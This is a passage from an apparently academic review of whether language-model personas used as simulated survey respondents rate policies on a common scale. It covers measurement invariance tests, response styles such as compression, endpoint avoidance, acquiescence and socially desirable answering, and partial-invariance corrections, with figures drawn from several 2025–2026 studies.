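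The available studies of the groups that matter most to a target utility compare attitudes without testing invariance. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 models adopt demographic personas and answer 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The personas' answers were substantially more correlated with one another than people's were. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a similar pattern for its 15 European attitude questions, with synthetic answers varying along about five effective dimensions and people's along nearly ten.

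It is tempting to conclude that configural invariance must fail if personas have half as many dimensions as people. That doesn't follow. One common measure of effective dimensions is the participation ratio, which is calculated from the correlation matrix. If all pairs of 15 questions have the same correlation r, it equals

15 / (1 + 14r²)

With r = .19 this gives about ten dimensions, and with r = .38 about five. A single latent variable could produce both results if the personas had stronger loadings or less noise. The studies show that simulated attitudes are too orderly, but only a factor model fitted to both groups could show whether the same latent variables underlie attitudes in both.

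Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, come closer to examining what DIF tests measure. They compared two open-weight models' answers with those of real Americans in the World Values Survey, across more than 70,000 respondent-item pairs. Persona prompts barely changed accuracy on most items. The large distortions occurred on a small set of questions and among underrepresented groups.

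DIF could produce such a pattern because it affects particular items for particular groups, but so could a mistake about what those groups believe. Taday Morocho and colleagues measured how well the answers matched, and either problem reduces the match. Separating the two would take several questions on each topic.

A failed invariance test is harder to interpret for national personas, because data from real countries often fail too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Alemán and Woods's warning that value orientations in the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A model that faithfully imitated respondents from each country would reproduce that failure. Unequal loadings between simulated Nigerians and Swedes could therefore be a sign of accuracy, though they would still make the summed ratings unreliable.

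The European Social Survey's short questionnaire about basic values would be a better place to start. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites two earlier studies, by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz and by Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, that found stronger evidence of metric invariance across countries for this questionnaire. If simulated Europeans failed a test that real Europeans pass, the likely cause would be the language model or its prompts.

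## Which answering habits make personas use a scale differently?

A failed invariance test shows that two groups' answers depend on the latent intensity in different ways, but doesn't show why. In surveys of people, a common cause is a response style, a habit of using the scale that doesn't depend on the question's content. Researchers have looked for four such habits in language models: staying close to the middle, avoiding one end of the scale, agreeing regardless of content, and giving the answer that makes the best impression.

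Suppose a persona with no such habits would rate policy X at 8 and policy Y at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how each habit could change these ratings.

| Habit | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Gap | What the habit disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 6 | Nothing |
| Compresses answers towards 5 by a third | 7 | 3 | 4 | Loadings shrink and thresholds move apart |
| Never answers below 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | The lowest thresholds |
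| Adds a point to everything | 9 | 3 | 6 | Intercepts rise, or all thresholds fall |
| Adds two points to Y because supporting it sounds kind | 8 | 4 | 4 | The intercept of a question about Y, or the apparent latent intensity if every question about Y is affected |

A sum of ratings depends on these gaps, and three of the four habits change them. How much a habit varies between personas largely determines whether it changes which policy wins.

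### Compression towards the middle

Compression is a stretch by a factor below 1, so it can also pass the metric test while changing a persona's influence on the sum. A persona that compresses its answers by a third has two thirds as much influence. In the graded response model, its thresholds are further apart, so it has to want an outcome more before it answers "very strongly".

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) measured response styles in 37 models that played Lithuanian employees. Across the 68 questions, the standard deviation of a respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. The table gives the average difference between the models and people, along with figures for five of the models. Endpoints are the lowest and highest answers on the scale, and the agreement index is explained below.

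| | Standard deviation of a respondent's answers | Endpoint answers (percentage points) | Midpoint answers (percentage points) | Agreement index (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 models | −0.40 | −22 | +17 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −15 | +6 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.39 | −24 | +17 | +0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.53 | −27 | +27 | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.44 | −26 | +23 | −0.54 |
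| Nova 2 Lite | −0.50 | −26 | +29 | +1.26 |

All 37 models gave less varied answers than people and used the endpoints less. This could reflect compression of the scale or a difference in opinion, since a persona described by 11 facts about an employee may have blander views than the real employee. A researcher would need questions with known answers, such as the calibration questions described earlier, to distinguish between these explanations.

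Differences between models matter when several models play the citizens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.03, and Claude Opus 4.8's about 0.66. If scale use accounted for the whole difference, a citizen played by Gemini would have about 1.6 times as much influence on the sum as the same citizen played by Claude.

The standard prompt told the models to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability, but this didn't solve the problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added these instructions because several models otherwise kept answering 3 on five-point questions. They then tested two other remedies on six models, an explicit instruction to answer like a real person and the inclusion of real people's answers in the prompt as examples. Neither closed the gap with the human data, and they conclude that the gap is structural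 rather than an artefact of prompting. Two failed remedies are limited evidence for such a general conclusion, but they do show that the obvious fixes are unreliable.

### Avoiding one end of the scale

Compression affects both ends of the scale, but a persona can also avoid only one. In the graded response model, a persona that hardly ever gives the lowest answer has a very low first threshold, while its other thresholds may be normal. The straight-line model has no parameter for this. It fits a line to answers that flatten out at the bottom, so the estimated loading is usually too small and the intercept may shift too.

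Song and Hong (September 2026) found an extreme case in the digital-skills answers of their 1,300 Korean personas, played by gpt-oss-120b. The 14 questions asked whether the persona could do things like send a file or scan for malware without help, with four answer options from "not at all" to "very much". The personas matched the adult population in age, education, region and sex, and Song and Hong compared them with 6,245 adults from a national survey.

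| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer, computer questions | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Lowest answer, mobile questions | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest answer to all seven computer questions | 14.2% | 0% |
| The same, among those aged 60 or over with primary education or less | 86.3% | 0% |
| Highest answer to all seven computer questions | 10.7% | 11.2% |

On the computer questions, the personas avoided only the bottom of the scale. They gave the highest answer to all seven questions about as often as people did. On the mobile questions, they did so less often than people (4.4% compared with 10.8%), so they may also have compressed their answers there.

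The model might have avoided "not at all" because the profiles didn't reveal who lacked the skills. Song and Hong checked this by giving 400 personas information about a similar real person's devices and internet use. The share of lowest answers rose, but only to about 1.3%. The 25 personas whose prompt said they hadn't used the internet in the past month gave the lowest answer to 17% of the computer questions and the second-lowest to 75%. The 374 real people who had reported the same thing gave the lowest answer 78% of the time.

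Song and Hong conclude that the model answered "not really" instead of "not at all" when a persona had no use to report. If so, part of the problem lies in how the model converts information into an answer. The evidence isn't conclusive. It comes from an unplanned analysis of 25 personas, whose prompts listed the devices they had but didn't state that they had no computer. Two other changes to the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and removing an instruction against stereotypes, had almost no effect.

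The model hardly ever used the lowest answer for any persona, so it may have followed the same rule for all of them. Even so, avoiding the lowest answer distorts some groups' scores far more than others'. It changes nothing for a skilled young persona, who never needs that answer, but an older persona with no computer skills should give it on all seven items. If answers are coded 1 to 4 and the model gives a 2 each time instead, the older persona's total is 14 rather than 7, and the difference from a fully skilled persona, who scores 28, shrinks from 21 points to 14. This unequal effect endangers comparisons between personas, because the differences would remain only if everyone's answers rose by the same amount.

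The questions measured digital skill, and a model that avoids "not at all" on them may not avoid it when a persona rates a policy. If it did avoid the lowest rating there, the most divisive policies would benefit. Suppose ten personas rate two policies on a five-point scale. For policy X, six answer 4 and four answer 1, for a total of 28. For policy Y, all ten answer 3, so Y wins with 30. If the model replaces every 1 with a 2, X's total rises to 32 and X wins, because its strongest opponents can no longer show how strongly they oppose it.

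An invariance test between personas could miss the model's avoidance of the lowest answer. If the first threshold is equally low for everyone, scalar invariance still holds. The thresholds would differ only if the model avoided the lowest answer more for some groups than for others. Cronbach's alpha doesn't reveal the problem either, since it was about .94 on both sets of questions, nearly as high as for people.

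One difference in Song and Hong's data looks more like a mistaken belief about a task than an answering habit. The personas rated scanning for malware as much harder, relative to the other tasks, than people did. A response style affects answers regardless of what the question is about.

### Agreeing with whatever the question proposes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it is. It matters when a researcher measures intensity by asking personas how far they agree with statements. Suppose a persona adds an amount a to every answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its answers to "I want the carbon tax" and "I would be glad if the carbon tax failed" are

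x₁ = τ₁ + λ₁·η + a

x₂ = τ₂ − λ₂·η + a

The researcher reverses the second answer so that high numbers always mean wanting the tax:

10 − x₂ = (10 − τ₂) + λ₂·η − a

Suppose a persona tends to agree with any statement, and it rates one statement that favours a tax and one that opposes it. Once the second rating is reverse-scored, the habit raises the first statement's intercept by a and lowers the second's by a. No single change in η, the persona's support for the tax, can explain both shifts, so the scalar test can detect the habit. The shifts also cancel out when the researcher adds the two scores. If all the statements favour the tax, a persona that agrees with everything looks like one that wants the tax more.

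The loadings stay the same in both cases. A utilitarian sum is therefore safe as long as the statements about the two policies point in the same direction, because the shift a raises both policies' ratings equally. But if one statement favours its policy and the other opposes its policy, reversing the opposing statement's score changes the gap between the policies by 2a.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, on two questionnaires with statements worded in both directions. Their index averages the answers to both kinds of statement before reverse-scoring, so real attitudes cancel out and only acquiescence remains. On average, the models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations, but individual models varied widely and eight of the 37 agreed less.

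Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models without personas on questions about legal texts, using several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. An acquiescent model would have given fewer of these answers. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

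The published counts do not strongly support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. When the question is "do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means "valid". GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 neutral English questions, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 "no"s to the "disagree" version, but it gave only 1,476. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Braun finds an increase for most models because he compares these "no"s with how often the models had chosen the second option, which has the opposite meaning. The simpler reading is that the models became less likely to accept the proposed description under every wording.

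Neither study supports the idea that language models generally agree too much. Braun used no personas and asked for classifications instead of attitudes, so his results also give little indication of how a simulated citizen would respond to a statement about policy.

### Giving the answer that makes a good impression

Socially desirable answering depends more on a question's content than the other habits do, because it raises only the answers that would impress someone. In policy ratings, it could affect a single question. For example, a persona may exaggerate how much it would give up for the carbon tax because sacrifice sounds noble, which raises that question's intercept. It could also affect every question about a policy that seems indecent to oppose, such as free school meals, making the persona appear to want the policy more than it does.

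In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured this habit with a personality questionnaire. They generated 50 personas with known scores on the Big Five personality traits. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played each persona twice, once instructed to answer honestly and once instructed to make a really good impression.

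The personas answered in two formats:

- **Ratings:** the persona rated how accurately each of 60 statements described it, from 1 to 7.
- **Graded forced choice:** the same statements appeared in 30 pairs. The persona chose which statement described it better and by how much, again from 1 to 7.

The two statements in each pair concerned different traits but were about equally desirable. For example, one pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", which both had the highest possible desirability score.

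Okada and colleagues used a graded response model to estimate the personas' traits from the ratings. For the pairs, they used a related model in which the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' utilities:

η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

Here μ is how well a statement fits the persona. If the wish to impress adds the same amount to both statements' utilities, it cancels out of the difference between them. A persona can rate itself highly on both respect and calmness, but it can't prefer each of them to the other.

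The study measured the effect of the instruction by dividing the average change in a trait score by the standard deviation of the personas' individual changes. Nine models and five traits gave 45 effect sizes for each format. All 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the desirable direction with ratings, but only four were significant with forced choice. Averaged over the traits, the effect size was above 0.5 for most models with ratings and typically below 0.5 with forced choice. The study advises against using a format when the effect size is above 0.5.

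An effect size can be large here even when the score changes little. If every persona's score rises by between 0.2 and 0.4 points, the average change is small, but dividing it by the even smaller standard deviation of the changes gives a large effect size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė criticize the same statistic for this reason. When they changed a persona's gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations, but the effect size was 0.40.

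However, traits estimated from forced choice usually matched the personas' true traits less closely than traits estimated from ratings did. Their correlation with the true traits was still .50 or above for most models. The weaker match may be partly due to having 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues therefore don't recommend forced choice in every case, and think ratings may be better when respondents have no reason to impress anyone.

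The study can't show which item parameters the habit disturbs. It fitted one model, with the same discriminations and thresholds, to both the honest and the flattering answers, so any change in how the personas used the scale had to appear as a change in personality.

The method would be hard to apply to politics because people disagree about which political views are admirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the statements for desirability without playing a persona. One pair combines "Don't talk a lot" with "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", which received nearly equal scores. A conservative persona may well find the second statement more admirable than a liberal persona does. The wish to impress would then not cancel out for either persona, and would push their answers in different directions. Okada and colleagues had removed two statements about voting partly because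 political attitudes would influence the answers.

The size of the problem for ordinary policy ratings is also unknown. The personas shifted their answers because the prompt told them to make a good impression, and a policy survey wouldn't normally include that instruction.

### Habits that every persona shares

A habit that all personas share can sometimes be ignored because it affects them all alike. For example, if every persona compresses its answers by a third, all the gaps shrink by a third and the same policy still ranks first.

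But some shared habits favour particular outcomes. If a persona adds the same constant to all its ratings, the difference between two outcomes' totals doesn't change, as shown earlier. If instead each of N personas adds an amount b_j to its rating of outcome j, the difference between the totals for X and Y changes by N·(b_X − b_Y). Suppose 100 personas would give parental leave 30 points less in total than a cut in fuel tax. If the model's bias toward kind-sounding answers adds half a point to each persona's rating of parental leave, parental leave gains 50 points and wins by 20. An invariance test between personas wouldn't detect this if the bias affects every persona and every question about parental leave equally.

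The same thing could happen if a persona prompt only partly replaces a model's default opinions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* asked ten commercial models for their views without a persona, and found that the answers were closer to the views of richer and better-educated Europeans. Suppose each persona's rating is 80% its own view and 20% the model's default. Personas whose views match the default would hardly change, and those who disagree with it would move towards it. The gap between a persona's ratings of X and Y would be 80% of the gap in its own views plus 20% of the gap in the model's defaults. The study didn't test personas, so this is only a possibility, but the example shows how applying the same mix to every persona could favour groups that already agree with the model.

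A habit that varies with the persona causes more trouble than one all personas share. If only the simulated Democrats add half a point to their ratings of parental leave, they appear to want it more than they do, and both the sum and the comparison between the parties are wrong. If the simulated Republicans compress their answers less than the Democrats do, they have more influence on every decision.

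Existing studies contain little evidence about how much these habits vary between personas. Okada and colleagues' effect sizes give some indication, because they divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the individual shifts. An effect size of 2, for example, means that the standard deviation is half the average shift. The larger the effect size, the more uniformly the model inflated the personas' scores. Shifts could still depend on the profile, since a persona that already rates itself 7 on every desirable statement cannot score any higher.

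Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report response styles for each model but not for each group of personas. They do compare groups on an overall score, from 0 to 1, for how closely a model's answers resemble the human data. For the median model, the largest difference was 0.061 between levels of education, 0.047 between men and women, and 0.044 between age groups. These differences are small, and chance may explain part of them because some groups had few members. The score also covers much more than scale use, so two groups with similar scores could still have different answering habits.

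## Do these tests make sense when one model plays every citizen?

The factor model treats a citizen's answers as effects of how much that citizen wants an outcome. But a simulated citizen may not want anything, in which case its answers have some other cause. Because a single model answers for every citizen, the ratings might also pass an invariance test for reasons unrelated to the citizens.

### Is there anything in a persona for the items to measure?

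Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the arm has no pulse. They rely on a definition of validity that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed in 2004. Under this definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the answers.

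Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality item about being inventive, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a standardized loading of .60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in the answers. When the researchers gave the same questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4, without a persona and at a temperature of 1, the loading was .25, or about 6% of the variance. They had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

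This is weak evidence against a latent trait. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so if GPT-4 had a definite level of open-mindedness, it would have been the same in every run. Factor analysis can only detect traits that vary between runs. The runs differed because of random sampling and because each run's earlier answers stayed in the context. Personas, by contrast, differ in their profiles.

Sühr and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model should count as an individual or a population. With simulated citizens, each persona counts as a separate respondent.

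### Do the answers reflect traits or habits?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 language models on 29 scales and tasks about personality and risk. They describe an answer as

x = m + d·(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait. The sign d is 1 for an ordinary item, such as one about worrying, and −1 for a reversed item, such as one about keeping calm. The term b is the respondent's habit of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the item.

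A respondent's average answer is θ + b on the ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on the reversed ones, apart from noise. If θ and b are unrelated, then across respondents

covariance of the two averages = variance of b − variance of θ

The covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in the habit. On a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people answered, the correlation between the two averages was −.69 to −.82 for people, depending on the trait, and +.61 to +.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the habit explains 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

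Consistent answers didn't rule out this problem. The models' Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. But their answers had almost no consistency on instruments with as many reversed items as ordinary ones. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the models' consistency and at −.41 with people's.

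Meyer and colleagues treated each model as a single respondent and used no personas, so their results are a concern when different models play different citizens, but less so when one model plays everyone. If that model's habit is the same for every persona, b is a constant and drops out of comparisons between personas.

A researcher can check this by wording half of her questions so that a high number means opposing the policy, then correlating the two halves' averages across personas. Suppose wanting the carbon tax has a variance of 4 across personas and the habit of giving high numbers has a variance of 1. The covariance between the two averages is then −3 and, with enough questions to average out the noise, their correlation is −.6. This check can't detect exaggeration, because a persona that exaggerates moves its two averages in opposite directions, as a persona with stronger wants would.

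*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* also found that differences between models reflect something other than the traits the questionnaires name. Among 50 models that answered 45 questionnaires without a persona, one component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores and was partly related to how readily a model claimed to have inner experiences. The models also answered as a typical human. A score that gave more weight to the items on which models disagreed less when answering this way had a correlation of .86 with the component. This suggests that some differences between models shrink when they answer for a person instead of themselves. That would help with questions such as "how disappointed would you be?", because the model can describe the nurse's disappointment without claiming to feel any.

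### Do a persona's answers predict anything else?

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared two ways of profiling eight open-weight models. One used the models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality. The other used the probability that each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to everyday requests and personal dilemmas. Human raters had already linked many of these replies to particular values and traits.

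Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings of a model's values or traits, with average correlations of .74 and .77, but these rankings correlated only .11 to .31 with rankings based on the replies.

The study then gave seven of the models eight simple personas, such as a left-wing person or someone over 80, and measured how each persona changed the model's values. It compared these changes with real group differences in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was .60 for a 40-item values questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. For the right-wing persona, the figures were .70 and −.69, so the persona prompt moved the questionnaire answers towards right-wing people's values and the replies away from them.

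Part of the discrepancy may come from the replies, which are a weak measure of values. Even when the replies were scored by human ratings instead of model probabilities, values explained only 8.4% of the variance, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. But people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so a model with stable values should show some agreement.

A persona's rating of the carbon tax may likewise predict little about what the persona does in other tasks. Suppose the nurse persona rates the tax at 8 and a fuel subsidy at 5, but argues for the subsidy when asked to draft a letter to her senator about energy policy. Her ratings might still be consistent across four intensity questions, but they wouldn't reflect a preference that holds outside the questionnaire. A researcher should check the ratings against the persona's choices in such tasks.

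### A latent intensity doesn't have to be a feeling

The factor model requires a quantity that depends on the persona and the outcome and influences the answers to all the questions about that outcome. Personas don't have to feel anything to meet this requirement. Researchers can look for such a quantity inside the language model and change it to see whether the answers change, which is impossible with people.

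*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* did this for choices between tasks. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices Google's Gemma-3-27B made without a persona prompt, then trained a linear formula to predict those utilities from the model's internal activations. The formula's weights define a direction in the activations, called a preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at .87.

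They then added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about .01 to .99, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This experiment meets Borsboom's second condition more directly than a questionnaire result does, because the researchers changed the quantity and observed the change in the choice.

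The vector also worked for personas that the researchers hadn't used to train it. One prompt made the model play an evil character, whose utilities correlated at −.15 with those of the plain assistant. The vector's predictions for the evil persona correlated at +.24 with that persona's utilities. If the vector had recorded only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been about −.15. In a separate test, the vector scored harmful tasks lower than benign ones for the assistant and higher for the evil persona.

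A correlation of .24 is modest, and each vector in the study was biased towards the persona it was trained on. The model was also choosing tasks to carry out, not rating policies. The study makes it plausible that personas have something like a latent intensity that is partly shared across them, but nobody seems to have tested this for policy ratings.

### Is factor analysis of personas "trivial and irrelevant"?

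*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* considers debates about whether models have a "real personality" metaphysical, and accepts human questionnaires as the right instruments for simulated people. It instead rejects factor analysis and invariance tests because even human data often fail them. It cites work in which the factor model for extraversion and openness generally had a CFI below .90 across countries. It argues that nobody can expect a simulation to resemble people more closely than human populations resemble one another. Simulated data will therefore fail whether the simulation is crude or very good, so these tests can't show whether simulations are improving.

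The study argues that researchers need a broader view than factor analysis gives. It measures the distance between personas' and people's average personality scores across ages. With 600 personas played by DeepSeek's chat model, the distance was 70.25 for ordinary generated profiles and 51.21 for profiles written in the style of a novel. For profiles of literary characters taken from Wikidata, it was 23.75.

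The argument depends on how closely a simulation can resemble people, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between personas. Two groups of personas can share a scale even if neither resembles anyone real. These comparisons don't always fail, either. Simulated men and women passed the metric test on three of four questionnaires.

The proposed alternative couldn't replace an invariance test anyway, because it compares only average scores.

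One of the study's other experiments supports treating a persona as a respondent. The researchers gave each of five personas the same personality test 300 times, with both a short and a detailed profile. The results varied less with the detailed profiles. A clustering method could barely separate the two most similar personas when their profiles were short (a score of .08, where 1 is perfect), but separated them well when the profiles were detailed (.92). At least on this model, a persona with enough detail has a fairly stable and recognizable pattern of answers, though two stable personas may still use the rating scale differently.

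### Does it help that one model writes every answer?

Human respondents may interpret "very strongly" differently partly because they learned the language from different people, whereas all the personas of one model share the same parameters and training data. Using only one model also rules out the large differences in answering habits that Meyer and colleagues found between models. Personas also seem to share part of the internal machinery for evaluating options, as the preference vector suggests. For these reasons, personas are more likely than people to share a common scale.

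Using one model for every persona doesn't guarantee measurement invariance, because the persona prompt is part of the input and can affect every step from evaluating an outcome to writing a number. The preference vector experiment offers a hint of this. The same range of pushes changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.81 for the least responsive persona and by 0.96 for the most responsive one. Each pair of tasks was pushed in both directions, so these changes are symmetric around one half, running roughly from 0.10 to 0.90 for the first persona and from 0.02 to 0.98 for the second. In log odds, the changes are about 4.5 and 7.8, so the same internal change had about 1.7 times as much effect on one persona as on the other.

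That comparison is rough because it uses averages over many pairs of tasks, and small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 can change the log odds a lot. A researcher could run a similar experiment on policy ratings. If the same push raised the nurse's ratings by two points and the student's by three, their scales might have different units. The researcher would still have to assume that the push changed how much the nurse and the student wanted the policies by the same amount.

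### Could a pass reflect only the wording of the questions?

The opposite worry is that using one model makes the test too easy to pass. Much of the structure that factor analysis finds in questionnaires is already present in their wording. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a model that predicted correlations from the items' text alone. Its predictions correlated at .59 with the observed correlations between single items and at .84 with those between whole scales. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports in its title that such methods perform "on par with human data".

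Suppose a language model picks one number s for how much a persona would want the carbon tax, then answers the three questions with 5 + 2s, 5 + 1.5s and 3 + s, plus some noise. These formulas depend only on how the questions are worded, so they are the same for Democrats and Republicans, and the ratings are bound to pass the metric and scalar tests. That result is correct, because both groups' answers depend on s in the same way, but it gives no information about how the model chose s. If the model exaggerates s for Republicans, the tests won't detect it.

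Sühr and colleagues make a related point about research on models' personalities. Following the psychologist Paul Meehl, they argue that a test supports a theory only if the theory could easily have failed it. A researcher can make an invariance test more demanding in two ways:

- **Less obvious questions.** *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrote items to hide what they measured, replacing "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going. For the 44-item personality questionnaire, the share of variance in a model's answers explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% on average. If intensity questions with varied wording still have equal loadings across personas, shared wording is a less likely explanation.
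- **A deliberate fault.** The researcher can tell the model to overstate disappointment for one group of personas. If the test detects this, a pass without the instruction counts for more.

*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) likewise warns that similarity in meaning between items can't replace data from respondents, since two items may seem related only because they use similar words.

### How models infer one answer from another

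Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, investigated where this structure comes from. They used data from 272 Taiwanese students who had filled in seven questionnaires on topics such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had a model answer the other six as that student, one item at a time. They repeated this with each questionnaire in turn, using 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

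The larger models, those with at least 7 billion parameters, reproduced the pattern of correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated it. The slope relating their correlations to the students' was 1.19 to 1.39 after correcting for measurement error in the students' answers. At a slope of 1.3, two correlations that differ by .30 among people would differ by .39 among personas.

For each of 16 traits, the researchers also found the direction in which the models' activations changed when the persona's answers went from low to high. In the largest Qwen model trained to follow instructions, the similarities between these directions correlated at .66 with the relationships between the traits among students. The correlation was at most .14 in models without instruction training.

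This agreement hardly changed when the study controlled for how similar the items' texts were. Its average across the 14 models fell from .115 to .113, and it fell by less than .03 in every model. So the internal structure doesn't just reflect text similarity, at least as the study measured it. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge they didn't show that the models use these directions to produce their answers.

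A plausible alternative to the wording explanation is that models learn a general theory of which traits go together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct closely matched the structure of people's impressions of fictional characters. A model could apply such a theory to every persona. Simulated Democrats and Republicans would then have equal loadings even if the real groups didn't. Neither study compared loadings between groups of personas, so this remains a conjecture.

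### Two claims that need different evidence

If the personas' ratings pass an invariance test, a researcher might conclude that the ratings are comparable as outputs of one model, or that they measure comparable preferences of the people portrayed.

The first claim means that when the model represents two personas as wanting a policy equally, it gives both the same rating, apart from noise. All the evidence for this claim can come from the model. Equal loadings on questions worded in both directions would support it, and so would a common stretch on vignettes, if the model keeps using each persona's scale when that persona rates other people. The researcher can also change how much a persona wants something by a known amount. In the preference vector study, adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" changed the persona's choices, and the vector predicted the changes well. If a similar sentence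 about the carbon tax makes the nurse and the student want the tax more by the same amount, it should raise their ratings equally.

The second claim also requires the model to be right about people. Suppose it represents the nurse and the student as wanting the tax equally and rates both at 8, but real nurses like her want it far more than real students like him. Then the first claim holds but the second doesn't, and no analysis of the ratings would reveal the error. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite an argument that prompts with a single attribute produce only a few generic personas. The ratings of a generic nurse and a generic student could be comparable with each other without representing any real person's views.

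Evidence for the second claim has to come from real people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* provides a useful design because each of its personas corresponds to a real person. For policy ratings, the researcher would compare the gap between a persona's ratings of two policies with the gap between the real person's ratings. Matching the order of the policies isn't enough. If a four-point gap for a persona corresponds to a two-point gap among real Democrats and a four-point gap among real Republicans, the sum gives Democrats' preferences twice the weight it should.

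People's ratings need correction before they can serve as the standard, because people also use scales differently. The researcher would have to give them calibration questions and check their corrected ratings against their behavior, such as how much time they spend campaigning for a policy. Even then, she would need to assume that giving up an hour is an equal sacrifice for everyone, or adjust for the differences.

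## What can be done with ratings that fail a test?

A researcher whose ratings fail an invariance test can try to correct them, or she can use only the part that doesn't depend on a common unit, for example by counting votes. Corrections keep the most information about intensity but need the most assumptions, while counting votes discards the intensities. Either way, she can also calculate how wrong the units would have to be before another policy won.

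### Freeing the questions that differ

Sometimes only one or two questions cause the failure. In 1989, Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed partial invariance for such cases. The researcher lets those questions' loadings or intercepts differ between groups and keeps the others equal. The remaining questions put the groups on a common scale, as anchors do in a DIF test.

Comparing groups usually requires at least two questions with equal loadings across groups, and comparing their levels also requires those questions to have equal intercepts. One question would fix the scale, but a test could never show that its loadings differ, because the software can always rescale the latent variable η until they match. With two questions, the ratio between their loadings also has to match across groups.

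Even when only two questions are treated as invariant, the choice of which two can be arbitrary. Suppose the variance of η is set to 1 for both personas, and four questions have loadings of 2, 2, 2 and 2 for the student and 2, 2, 3 and 3 for the nurse.

| Questions kept equal | Nurse's loadings | Standard deviation of the nurse's η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.33, 1.33, 2, 2 | 1.5 |

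Both versions fit the data equally well. In the first, the nurse's wants are as strong as the student's, and the model overstates her answers to questions 3 and 4. In the second, her wants are 1.5 times as strong, and the model understates her answers to questions 1 and 2. The researcher's choice of anchors therefore determines how much weight the nurse gets.

Partial invariance works very well when the researcher knows which questions are faulty. In *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013) simulated two groups of 500 whose latent means differed by 0.5. Two of the four items had intercepts that differed by a full point between the groups. A model with all intercepts held equal estimated the difference in means at 2.37, while a model that let those two intercepts differ estimated it at 0.50. But when all four intercepts differed by 0.2 in the same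 direction, partial invariance gave an estimate of 0.79, because a shift shared by every item looks like a real difference.

To find the faulty questions, the researcher usually frees the parameter that would improve the fit most, refits the model and repeats. The final list depends on the order in which she frees the parameters, as Raudenská and Hanzlová warn in *Nový přístup v testování ekvivalence na příkladu měření subjektivního blahobytu*, a Czech study of well-being surveys. Lai (2021) adds that so many rounds of refitting can fit the model to chance patterns in the data. With personas, she can at least choose the questions using one set of outcomes and test the choice on a new set.

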